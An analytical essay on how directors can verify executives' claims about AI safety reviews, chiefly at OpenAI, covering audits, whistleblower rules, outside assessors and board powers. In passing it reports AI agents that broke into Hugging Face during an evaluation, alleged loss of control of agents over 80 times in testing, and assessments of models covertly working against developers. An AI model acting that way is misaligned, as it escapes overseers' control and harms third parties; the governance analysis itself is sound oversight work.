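The form deals best with misreports. Each form has one name on it, so it is clear whom an executive is citing. It is still unclear which lawyer, if any, Altman was citing in 2023. An executive who leaves a friendly meeting wrongly thinking that the review board said yes will soon learn otherwise, because there will be no form. The "not considered" line makes half-truths harder to tell, since anyone who reads the decision also sees what it did not cover.

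A signer can still lie about the facts, and people who fill in many forms start copying the last one. Requiring a link to new test results helps a little, because the date shows when results are old. The bigger problem is that someone could release a model without filing a form at all. A developer can reduce this risk by configuring its serving system, the software that runs models for users, to require a form number before starting any model version. Engineers will need an emergency override, and the system should automatically notify the review board whenever someone uses it.

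### The completeness test

To find releases that are missing from a review board's files, an auditor has to start from a list that the review process didn't produce. Financial auditors do this when they suspect that a company has left sales out of its accounts. They start from the shipping documents and look for each shipment in the ledger, because checking the ledger's existing entries wouldn't reveal a missing sale. Likewise, an auditor who checks only the board's files will miss any release that has no file.

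At an AI developer, the shipping documents are the serving logs, which record the model versions that answered users' requests. Suppose the logs show 40 deployments in a year and the review board has 36 records. At least four deployments have no record. There could be more than four, because some of the 36 records may concern models that never launched, so the auditor has to match individual items and not just totals. If each record does match a deployment, the remaining four might turn out like this:

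| Deployment | Explanation the team gives | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| A | An approved model under a new name | Confirms that the two files are identical |
| B | An older approved version, brought back after a fault | Checks that the approval hasn't expired |
| C | A change that falls under a standing exemption | Reads the exemption |
| D | A small trial for one customer | Finds no exemption, and tells the review board and the directors |

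The auditor can't skip the third column, because a team that had changed a model might still describe it as "an approved model under a new name."

If OpenAI had deployed all three of the disputed GPT-4 enhancements, this test would have shown that two lacked approval, and Toner would not have needed another way to find out. The auditor would only have had to compare two lists, not judge whether Altman was lying or confused.

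A computer can match tens of thousands of deployments, but people have to read the records to check whether the review board looked at the version that users got, and whether it did so before launch. At a company with many releases, they will have to read a sample. If 5% of releases skipped a proper review, an auditor who reads 59 randomly chosen records has about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one, because the chance that all 59 are fine is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. At a company with only 300 releases, the chance of finding one is about 97%.

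Random sampling can reveal that releases regularly skip review, but it can easily miss a single hidden release. If 1% of a very large number of releases skipped review, an auditor would need to read 299 records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one of 300 releases skipped review, a sample of 59 would include it only about one time in five, and an executive hiding one release would presumably hide an important one. Auditors should therefore read every record for major new models and sample the small updates, and they have to choose the sample themselves.

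The test cannot cover anything left off the starting list, which should come from the engineers who run the servers or from billing, not from the product team. Even then, the list can be incomplete. Microsoft ran its own test of GPT-4 in India through Bing, so OpenAI's serving logs might not have shown it. A list of everyone outside OpenAI who held a copy of the model would have been a good place to look. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an evaluation, so a list of released products would not have included them either. Records of jobs on the company's own computers would have included that evaluation.

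The completeness test doesn't show whether a review was done well. It also doesn't show whether the chief executive has described only the favorable parts of a record that does exist.

### Internal audit that reports to the directors

Someone who doesn't work for the executives in charge of the releases has to run this test. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues for giving such work to a permanent internal audit team. The team would be independent of senior management, evaluate how well the company manages its risks, and report directly to the directors, usually through their audit committee.

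Schuett places this team in the Three Lines Model, a common way to divide responsibility for risk. The first line builds and sells the product and is responsible for its risks. The second line offers expert help to the first and challenges it. The third line, internal audit, stays out of daily operations and tells the directors whether the other two are doing their jobs. At OpenAI, the research and product teams are the first line and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is roughly the second. OpenAI's published framework does not describe a third line.

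Schuett argues that internal auditors could identify risk practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and receive reports from whistleblowers. He cites studies that associate internal audit with better fraud prevention and stronger internal controls. This evidence is encouraging but indirect. Well-run companies may be more likely both to hire auditors and to have less fraud, and Schuett knew of no earlier study of internal audit at frontier AI developers.

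When accounts conflict, the most useful thing an internal auditor could do is go through the minutes of the directors' meetings, mark every statement about a safety review, and look for the document behind each one. A statement such as "The review board approved three enhancements" would take perhaps an hour to check. Comparing what the directors heard with the whole decision exposes half-truths that the completeness test misses. The auditor would still miss an assurance that the chief executive gave a director over the phone.

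Schuett names three limits of internal audit: it adds friction, senior management can capture it, and its benefits depend on individual auditors' ability to spot bad practices.

Capture is the most serious of these problems because the audit is meant to check the chief executive's word. An auditor whose bonus depends on the chief executive will tend to support the chief executive's account. The directors should appoint the head of audit, set that person's pay, and meet them regularly with no executives in the room. The dependence on able auditors matters less here than elsewhere, because an ordinary auditor can spot an approval dated two days after the launch without the rare expertise needed to judge the quality of a biological-weapons test.

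How much friction an audit causes depends on its design. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses audit design under four headings.

**Scope.** Auditors can examine the models themselves, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), or the company's governance, which includes safety committees, overrides and the "release gates" that a model must pass. Gomez and colleagues rate audits of models as the most expensive and disruptive, and the fastest to go out of date. They rate governance audits lowest on all three. These ratings are the researchers' judgments rather than measurements, but they are encouraging for a board that wants to check whether management reports reviews accurately, because that is a question of governance.

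The audit team can consist of employees, an outside firm, or a chief audit executive on the staff who brings in outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues favour the last option because it lets the company give different people different levels of access while still getting some outside credibility. It should also make the team harder for a chief executive to control, since he or she would have to win over the outsiders as well.

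**Frequency.** Audits can be yearly, continuous or somewhere in between. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit could come three releases late. The completeness test could run weekly once someone has automated the matching. The comparison with the minutes is needed only after each directors' meeting.

Auditors' access might be limited to policies and organisation charts, or it might extend to internal reports, then to staff interviews and incident records, and then to logs, test results and code. More access improves audits but increases the risk of leaks. To check management's accounts of safety reviews, auditors would need interviews, incident records and some logs, but not the model's weights, which a thief would want most.

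According to Gomez and colleagues, a company that signs the European code of practice must make someone responsible for assessing whether its risk management is adequate, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The code does not specify who does the assessing.

OpenAI would also have to decide which directors its auditors report to. When it restructured in October 2025, it signed an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) that provides for an Audit and Risk Committee of independent directors at the for-profit. Auditors would normally report to that committee. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the Foundation, so it would need its own copy of their reports.

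### Staff and information for the directors

Directors sometimes need an answer within a week, which may be sooner than an auditor's planned schedule allows. To get one, they need the right to see the relevant information and someone with time to examine it.

Kolter can observe the for-profit's board because paragraph 10 of the agreement with the California Attorney General gives that right to whoever chairs the SSC. The chair can also attend that board's committee meetings and receives everything the company regularly shares with the board, plus any additional information it shares with the board about AI safety and security.

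This right is strong, but it only entitles Kolter to the information the for-profit's directors get. If management doesn't tell them about a skipped review, paragraph 10 doesn't entitle him to hear about it either. He would need to use the SSC's separate right to demand reports, and he would have to know which reports to demand.

Under paragraph 13, the for-profit must give the Foundation, free of charge, the services the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. These can include access to models, advanced research and the for-profit's employees. If the organisations disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The for-profit can't end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent.

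On paper, the Foundation can decide for itself how much help the SSC gets. But nearly all the people who would vote on a disagreement are also directors of the for-profit, and borrowed employees might be cautious in their findings because they would later return to working for the chief executive. The SSC would do better to hire a few people of its own and use paragraph 13 to get them access.

The SSC may not have any staff of its own. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of dedicated oversight staff, although the Foundation had hired people for grantmaking and general operations. The Foundation also had no chief executive. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish specific figures for the money, people and technology it gives the committee, so that outsiders could track them over time. A lack of public evidence doesn't prove there were no oversight staff, but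 if there were any, OpenAI could easily have said so.

The main change since then is Christiano's appointment. He is an observer on the for-profit's board, not a member, so he seems to be the second Foundation-only director that OpenAI had promised California by late October 2026. Unlike most directors, he can read a technical report and see what is missing from it. But he is still a senior adviser at the US government's AI standards centre, where he recuses himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations, so he brings the committee more expertise but not necessarily much more time. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement doesn't mention staff, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced any by early December.

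Even two full-time people would make a large difference. They could read the SAG's original decisions, talk to evaluators between meetings, and run the completeness test themselves if the company had no internal auditor. They would be well placed to catch half-truths and the more obvious omissions, but would still struggle to find anything that people had agreed to keep out of writing.

### Reports from employees

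Evaluators and engineers often know about things nobody wrote down. An anonymous reporting channel costs a company little to run, but most of the risk falls on the employee who uses it, because colleagues may work out who made the report.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to have such a channel. According to FindLaw's text of the law, current to January 2026, covered employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company has broken SB 53's rules for developers or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The company must then update the employee monthly on its investigation and what it has done in response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly.

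If the employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company has no duty to share the report with that person, but the law doesn't explicitly forbid anyone from doing so. If the accused is the chief executive, the other officers who receive the report all work for that person. A developer could fix this by sending any accusation against an officer only to independent directors.

Quarterly reporting is also slow. Major releases come about every 110 days, so if an employee sends a warning the day after a quarterly report, the model could launch before the directors see it. The law requires only a minimum frequency, so a company could pass on any report about an upcoming release within a day. At OpenAI, the law's "directors" are presumably those of the for-profit, who include most members of the SSC. Kolter, the SSC's chair, isn't one of them, but he should still see the quarterly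 reports because paragraph 10 entitles the chair to what those directors regularly receive. It doesn't give Christiano the same right.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law opens the channel only to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That surely includes an evaluator, but it may not include the product engineer who knows that an "incremental update" was actually a larger change, or the assistant who typed the minutes. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections before it passed, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Developers can open their channels to everyone, and they should do so to help check accounts of reviews.

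Covered employees have fairly strong protection against retaliation. A company may not punish them for reporting a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or a covered colleague who has the power to investigate or correct it. An employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the report. A court can order temporary relief during the case, and it must consider how the punishment might frighten other employees when deciding whether to do so.

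That list of recipients leaves out outside assessors such as METR. It may also leave out Kolter and Christiano, who are directors only of the Foundation, though a court might well decide that they have authority over the for-profit's staff. An employee would therefore be safer telling the attorney general or a manager before telling Kolter, even though he chairs the committee that oversees safety. California's general whistleblower law applies alongside SB 53 and may fill part of the gap.

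Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The researchers dispute this. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

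Korbak, Wang and Balesni give their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the SSC and the SAG. They write that the company was still developing its rules for outside contact during the investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow the rules in place at the time. Wang had delegated access to an executive's email, opened a sensitive message by accident and, by her account, reported it within minutes. The three write that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and they ask OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outsiders.

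Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right about the firings. Management should easily be able to produce dated copies of its "clear policies", and publishing the relevant pages would answer much of the letter. Whoever is right, an evaluator who believes that talking to METR can end a career will talk to METR less, so directors should read less into a lack of complaints.

People who have left over safety have mostly disclosed opinions rather than records. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that developers were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control", Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. The warning is serious, but a director can't learn from it which model skipped which review. The letter from Korbak and colleagues gives more detail about how OpenAI treated them than about any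 release. It contains no allegation that someone misled the directors about a review. They may have had no such allegation to make, or may have thought it unwise to publish one.

Employees rarely expose false reports to directors, partly because they don't know what the chief executive told the board. The directors have that account, but they lack the employees' knowledge of what happened to the model. A director can solve both problems by sending an evaluator the paragraph of the board paper that describes the evaluator's work and asking whether it is right. This takes five minutes and doesn't require a whistleblower. A frightened evaluator may still say yes, so the director should ask several people separately and give them room to add what the paragraph left out.

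### Outside assessors

The most expensive check is to have outsiders review management's claims. They can publish their findings and don't rely on the chief executive for promotion, but they need the company to give them access. Most of the argument about OpenAI's new programme has been about how much access they get.

OpenAI had tried something similar after the Hugging Face attack, when it let two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigate. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. So even when a company opens its records, a small team may not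 have time to read them.

The programme that OpenAI announced in November 2026 is longer and better organised. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says assessors' access includes model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and talks with the researchers responsible. Not every assessor gets all of it. The table combines what ITPro, thezvi and Mother Jones report about the four assessors.

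| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff it can speak to, and may withhold information for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed; a second study, of monitoring, still needs an agreed scope |
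| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; it can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Goodfire is the least like an independent assessor. thezvi thinks its role resembles contract work and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may still be valuable for safety, but directors shouldn't treat it as a check on management.

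Critics object most strongly to the limits on assessors' conversations with employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the two can discuss anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees at all and that none can read the company's Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's September promise of "employee-like access" an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to drop quietly.

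OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can get official statements about things they learn informally. The point about standards is fair, since METR's October statement that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's is more an aim than a standard. But OpenAI didn't address Slack, and an employee with something awkward to report is unlikely to want the company involved from the start.

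Slack messages matter a great deal in disputes between leaders. By Al-Sibai's account, Altman made his claim about GPT-4 Turbo in a Slack message, so an assessor under the present terms could have spent four months on site without seeing the most important document. OpenAI has some good reasons not to open all its messages, because they contain personal matters and showing an assessor legal advice might waive the company's privilege. A workable compromise would let an assessor request all messages about the review of one named model. OpenAI's lawyers could remove the privileged ones, as long as they listed what they had removed.

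Under the attestation rules, OpenAI must confirm what employees say before Apollo can publish it. These rules are better than critics allow, because they stop an assessor from publishing rumors and force the company either to confirm a statement or to refuse, which Apollo can report. If OpenAI confirmed that a model had passed review when it hadn't, there would be a dated, formal record of the false statement. Directors could adopt the same rule for their own meetings.

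A larger problem is that nobody has asked these assessors to check management's account of reviews. thezvi notes that none of the four projects covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The projects are well suited to checking a claim such as "our monitors would catch this behaviour", where an internal team may have fooled itself, but they wouldn't help with "the review board approved this" unless someone found the answer by chance. Transluce's follow-up, planned for early 2027, comes closest to checking management's account, because OpenAI intends to share how test results feed into decisions on releases.

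Assessing a company's most capable model on a fixed date avoids part of the problem, because the assessment doesn't depend on anyone deciding whether a release is covered. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR its most capable internal model and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to repeat at intervals instead of following releases. METR still had to rely on each company to identify its most capable model, and the companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

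Outsiders with legal powers can also have trouble getting a full list. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI's spokesman answered that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort", including its own technical report and a separate independent one, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Both statements could be true, because a company can publish a great deal about one incident and very little about the rest. If OpenAI can count the incidents, it must have some kind of list. The SSC could ask for that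 list without a subpoena and compare it with the incidents that management had reported.

Anthropic was first to promise embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and Altman made OpenAI's pledge in response. Anthropic does not seem to have published terms as detailed as Apollo's, so it's too early to say whether its assessors will be any freer. In disputes like the ones at OpenAI, an assessor's right to get the original review record for any model they name, on the day they ask, would matter more than most other terms at either company.

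## The power to stop a release, and what happens when directors use it

A director who asks for a review record and learns that none exists has found a problem, but stopping the release takes a separate power. The director may have to use that power while people still disagree about the facts. OpenAI's directors used their most drastic power in November 2023, and it went badly for them. Since 2024, a committee of directors has used a much milder power several times, apparently without trouble.

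### Four powers

Directors who doubt what management has told them can delay one release, require safeguards, order an investigation or remove the chief executive. These powers differ mainly in how much directors need to know before using them and how much damage results if the directors are wrong.

| Power | What directors should know first | Cost if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delay one release | A required approval is missing or disputed | Days or weeks of lost sales |
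| Require safeguards | Which risk worries them, and what would reduce it | Extra work, and perhaps a less useful product |
| Order an investigation | There is a question worth answering | Staff time and some awkwardness |
| Remove the chief executive | They can no longer rely on this person | Possibly the company |

In the earlier worked example, a chief executive claimed that the lawyers had exempted a model, the lawyer denied it, and there was an 80% chance that no exemption existed. That probability is more than enough for directors to hold a release for two days, but far too low to fire anyone, because it includes honest confusion as well as lies, and there is still a 20% chance that the chief executive was right.

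If dismissal is the only response a board can realistically make, it has to either overreact to a single disputed statement or let it go. Most boards would let it go, and the chief executive knows this, so the threat of dismissal does little to discourage a careless claim about one review. Even after firing the chief executive, directors still wouldn't know whether the review board had seen the model due out that week.

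Using the milder powers first also leaves a record. If directors ask a chief executive for the approvals of three releases in a year and receive none, they can show the three dated requests to employees, investors or a judge.

Directors may keep delaying releases when they should be replacing the person who misleads them. The milder powers also depend partly on the power to dismiss the chief executive, who could otherwise ignore an order to halt. A board therefore needs all four powers.

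Legally, OpenAI's directors had all four powers in 2023, because a board that controls a company can order a delay or an inquiry as well as a dismissal. In practice, they had no committee that reviewed releases, and they couldn't delay ChatGPT because it was already out when Toner learned of it on Twitter. Removing Altman was the only power they could use without first getting information from him.

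### Five days in November 2023

On Friday, 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors (Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever) removed Altman as chief executive and as a director. In the announcement, which Harrison Dupré quotes, they said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day. Murati became interim chief executive.

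The directors had a good deal of material by then, including Sutskever's 52-page memo, but they didn't show it to the staff. Hagey reported that they felt unable to reveal how much of the evidence had come from Murati. They had counted on her to calm the employees, but she joined the executives pressing the directors for an explanation.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had heard about the decision only shortly before the public did. It offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, while other investors pushed for his return. Employees also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. They complained, among other things, that the directors had never given written evidence for their allegations.

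The executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever's deposition, Toner answered that it would be consistent. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that for him the answer at the time was "definitely" no. Toner's position is defensible in principle, since a nonprofit devoted to safe AI might have to prefer no company to a dangerous one. But it could persuade only people who thought the danger was that serious, and the directors had given the staff no reason to think so.

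Late on Tuesday, 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. The directors had formal authority over the company, but the employees and investors who could leave had more power in practice.

### Two readings of the removal

One view is that the directors acted reasonably on a pattern of complaints, even though they could not prove any single one. Suppose they had five complaints about Altman's honesty and thought each was 60% likely to be true. They couldn't have relied on any one complaint, but if the five were independent, the chance that all of them were false would be about 1%. That would be a sound reason to stop trusting someone, and directors don't need proof that would hold up in court to replace a chief executive. This view would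 also fit Toner's testimony that no single action led to the vote.

The calculation supports the complaints much less strongly if they share a source, as many of these did. If all five depended on Murati and were either all true or all false, the chance that they were all false would be 40%.

Sutskever himself gave the other reading, that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, report his trial testimony that he had spent months gathering evidence. The process could still have been rushed, because the directors checked little of that evidence and made no adequate plan for how the staff would react. Sutskever is not a neutral judge of this, because he voted for the removal and turned against it within days, and blaming inexperience is kinder to him than some other explanations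 would be.

The directors may also have acted before they were ready because they expected to lose Toner as a colleague, although nobody in the published testimony gives this as the reason. In October 2023 Toner published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, praised OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Sutskever thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate", discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea.

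The decision is easier to defend than the way the directors carried it out. They lacked a few verified facts that they could have shown employees without exposing anyone to retaliation. The Deployment Safety Board's record of which GPT-4 enhancements it had approved would have been ideal, because it was a document rather than a person's account.

General accusations are also easy to deflect. At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked Altman whether he was "completely trustworthy" and cited what former directors had said about him. Gold and Delouya report that Altman mostly asked Molo to point him to specific testimony, or said he wasn't aware of the accusations. Altman would have found it harder to answer that way if Molo had shown him a claim that there were three approvals, alongside a record of only one.

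### The WilmerHale review

After Altman's return, OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine what had happened. Taylor and Summers oversaw the work, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers had interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary, they concluded that:

- the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him
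- the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers
- the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without giving Altman a chance to respond
- they had expected the removal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company

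Toner and McCauley objected in The Economist in May 2024 that OpenAI had given few specifics to support the conclusion and had not released the report to employees, the press or the public. Taylor and Summers replied there a few days later. They wrote that both women had given the reviewers ample input, and that the reviewers had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern required replacing Altman. They added that they had found him highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact.

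Taylor and Summers make a good point about the effort involved, since WilmerHale's lawyers looked at far more evidence than the former directors did. Taylor and Summers' own experience of Altman is weaker support. A chief executive who has just been fired for a lack of candour and then reinstated has every reason to be candid with the new directors, so his behaviour in those six months doesn't reveal much about how he behaved in 2022.

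The bigger problem is that the published summary doesn't address the disputed statements. WilmerHale was very well placed to find out whether Altman had told the directors that the Deployment Safety Board approved three enhancements, and how many it had actually approved. The summary's finding about product safety doesn't resolve these questions, because a director can think a model is harmless and still lose trust in a chief executive who misreports how it was reviewed.

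OpenAI had some reason to keep the full report private, since Musk had sued the company about a week before the summary came out and witnesses may have expected confidentiality. But OpenAI could have published a page of findings on the few disputed statements without releasing any interviews. General Motors gave Congress and regulators a much more embarrassing report while it faced lawsuits over deaths.

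### What the Safety and Security Committee can do now

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can formally use the milder powers. OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General sets out the committee's position.

Under Paragraph 8, the for-profit's board must consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues, and not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". A director who votes to hold back a profitable model therefore doesn't have to argue that stockholders will gain in the long run. But the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and an executive could still argue in good faith that releasing a model sooner, to beat a less careful rival, serves that mission.

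Under paragraph 9, the SSC has "an effective approval right" over the for-profit's actions relating to safety and security. The SSC belongs to the Foundation, so it needs a contract to have this right. OpenAI must promptly send the contract and any material amendments to the attorney general.

Paragraph 11 lets the SSC require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the model's risk is below the thresholds that would normally prevent release. This power is especially useful when leaders' accounts conflict, because management can't settle the matter by pointing to good test scores. The SSC could hold a model solely because nobody can produce the record of its review. OpenAI must also give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. Delaware's attorney general obtained a similar commitment on halting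 releases, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

Directors can use a right to halt a release only if they know about it, whereas a requirement for the SSC's approval holds back even a model the committee hasn't heard about. Paragraph 9 could therefore be a stronger check than paragraph 11, depending on how OpenAI wrote the contract.

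Paragraph 11 mentions halting a release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested before release. The SSC could probably demand limits on such tests as a safeguard, since its oversight extends to model development. The wording is less clear about whether it could stop a training run or an evaluation altogether.

The SSC can also investigate, at least by requiring reports from management. It can't dismiss the chief executive by itself. The for-profit's directors can, and the Foundation's full board can remove those directors.

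### Kolter's testimony

In November 2025 Kolter told O'Brien that the committee could request delays until the company had put certain safeguards in place. He declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. But at the Musk trial on 12 May 2026, he testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," according to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain. He said the committee had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for information before its final review, and that there had been no pushback when it used its authority.

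The two formal delays are the best public evidence that directors can delay an OpenAI release without causing a crisis. Nobody outside the company seems to have noticed them at the time, whereas nearly all employees threatened to leave after the board removed Altman.

The delays caused by questions may be the more useful precedent for conflicting accounts. A committee that asks to see the review board's decision before its own final review can hold up a release without accusing anyone. Kolter's mention of a "final review" also suggests that releases that reach the SSC normally wait for that review, so the approval right may work in practice.

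Kolter named no models, dates or lengths of delay, at least in the passages that Not For Private Gain quotes. It is hard to say whether two delays is a lot without knowing how many releases the committee reviewed. He was also testifying in a case where OpenAI stood to benefit from showing that its nonprofit was really in charge. But he was under oath, and colleagues and documents could have contradicted a false count.

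"No pushback" could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays that management didn't much mind. Kolter said that the SSC "requested" delays, while the agreement allows it to require them. Requests work as well as orders while management grants them, but management could refuse one if the two sides disagreed about something expensive. A real test would be delaying a flagship model by several weeks while a competitor launched its own, and no such case is public.

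Kolter testified roughly two months before the Hugging Face attack. His account of releases does not show what the committee knew about the test or whether the committee could have stopped it.

### What could weaken the committee

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the for-profit's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics of the restructuring. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains the overlap as a way to advance the mission and commercial success together and "avoid fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because directors who know the business can ask better questions, and two hostile boards could paralyse the company.

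The overlap would matter most if the for-profit ignored an order from the SSC. The Foundation would have to enforce its contract, and nine of the 11 people deciding whether to do so would also be directors of the company that had broken it. The SSC has a similar but smaller overlap. In November 2025, three of its members sat on both boards. If all three remain, Christiano's arrival means that two of the five members serve only the Foundation.

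Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY would join both boards. Not For Private Gain points out that both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. D'Angelo, Altman and Brockman have personal stakes in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the California agreement, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Paragraph 8 forbids directors to consider such interests in safety decisions. The interests don't prove that anyone would vote against a necessary delay, but nobody can observe whether a director considered them. The agreement's main remedy for divided loyalties is annual training, which the for-profit's compliance officer helps to provide.

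There is a more basic uncertainty about the contract behind the approval right. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about it, including whether it was still in force. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the SSC must approve every release or only those it asks about, how long it has to answer, whether silence counts as approval, or whether the right would survive OpenAI's planned public offering. The attorney general should have a copy, which is some protection. OpenAI could easily publish these terms, since they concern procedure and wouldn't help anyone steal or misuse a model.

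OpenAI hasn't publicly defined "safety and security" either. Kolter interprets the phrase broadly, and told O'Brien that the committee's concerns range from biological weapons and cyberattacks to chatbots' effects on people's mental health. But his opinion may not determine what the contract covers, and management will often be the first to decide whether an action involves safety. An executive who describes a new model as a routine commercial update could keep it from both the Safety Advisory Group and the SSC. OpenAI could largely fix this by letting the SSC decide whether it has authority in doubtful cases.

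Taylor testified at the trial that the for-profit is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain cites this as a sign that OpenAI undervalues the nonprofit's oversight. His answer is weak evidence for that, because the question was about staff for safety research, which the Foundation doesn't claim to do. Even so, the SSC would need Taylor's support in a serious dispute with management, and it would be reassuring to hear him describe oversight as one of the Foundation's main jobs.

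### The second Foundation-only director

Christiano was appointed on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI's deadline for having a second director who serves only the Foundation. California and Delaware worded that requirement differently.

Delaware asked for at least two Foundation directors who don't serve on the for-profit's board, including the SSC's chair. Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies that. California's wording is less clear, because paragraph 14 of the agreement calls for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit). Christiano counts if "current" refers to whoever is a director at the deadline, but not if it refers to October 2025, when the parties signed.

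OpenAI had promised that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving exclusively on the Foundation's board. This slightly favours the stricter reading, because it sounds like an existing director giving up a seat at the for-profit. But OpenAI has probably complied, since even the critical *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment met the requirement, "but just barely", and neither attorney general seems to have objected.

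The two readings lead to different boards. Moving an existing director would have left eight of ten Foundation directors on both boards. Adding Christiano left nine of eleven on both, nearly the same proportion but with one more person who has two loyalties.

In a disputed safety review, Christiano's judgment may matter more than the vote count. In his statement on joining, he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at about 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, stressing that these estimates were subjective. He also listed slowing development "as necessary" among the steps developers can take on their own. A director with those views is unlikely to approve a model on the promise that its paperwork will arrive next week, but he has only one vote on a committee that may have five.

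### Anthropic's trust after the public offering

Anthropic gives no outside body a direct equivalent of the SSC's halting right. It relies on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove certain directors and is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes their backgrounds as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Under the original design, the trust chose one of five directors at first and would eventually choose three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Under the structure set out in the prospectus for Anthropic's public offering, the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board.

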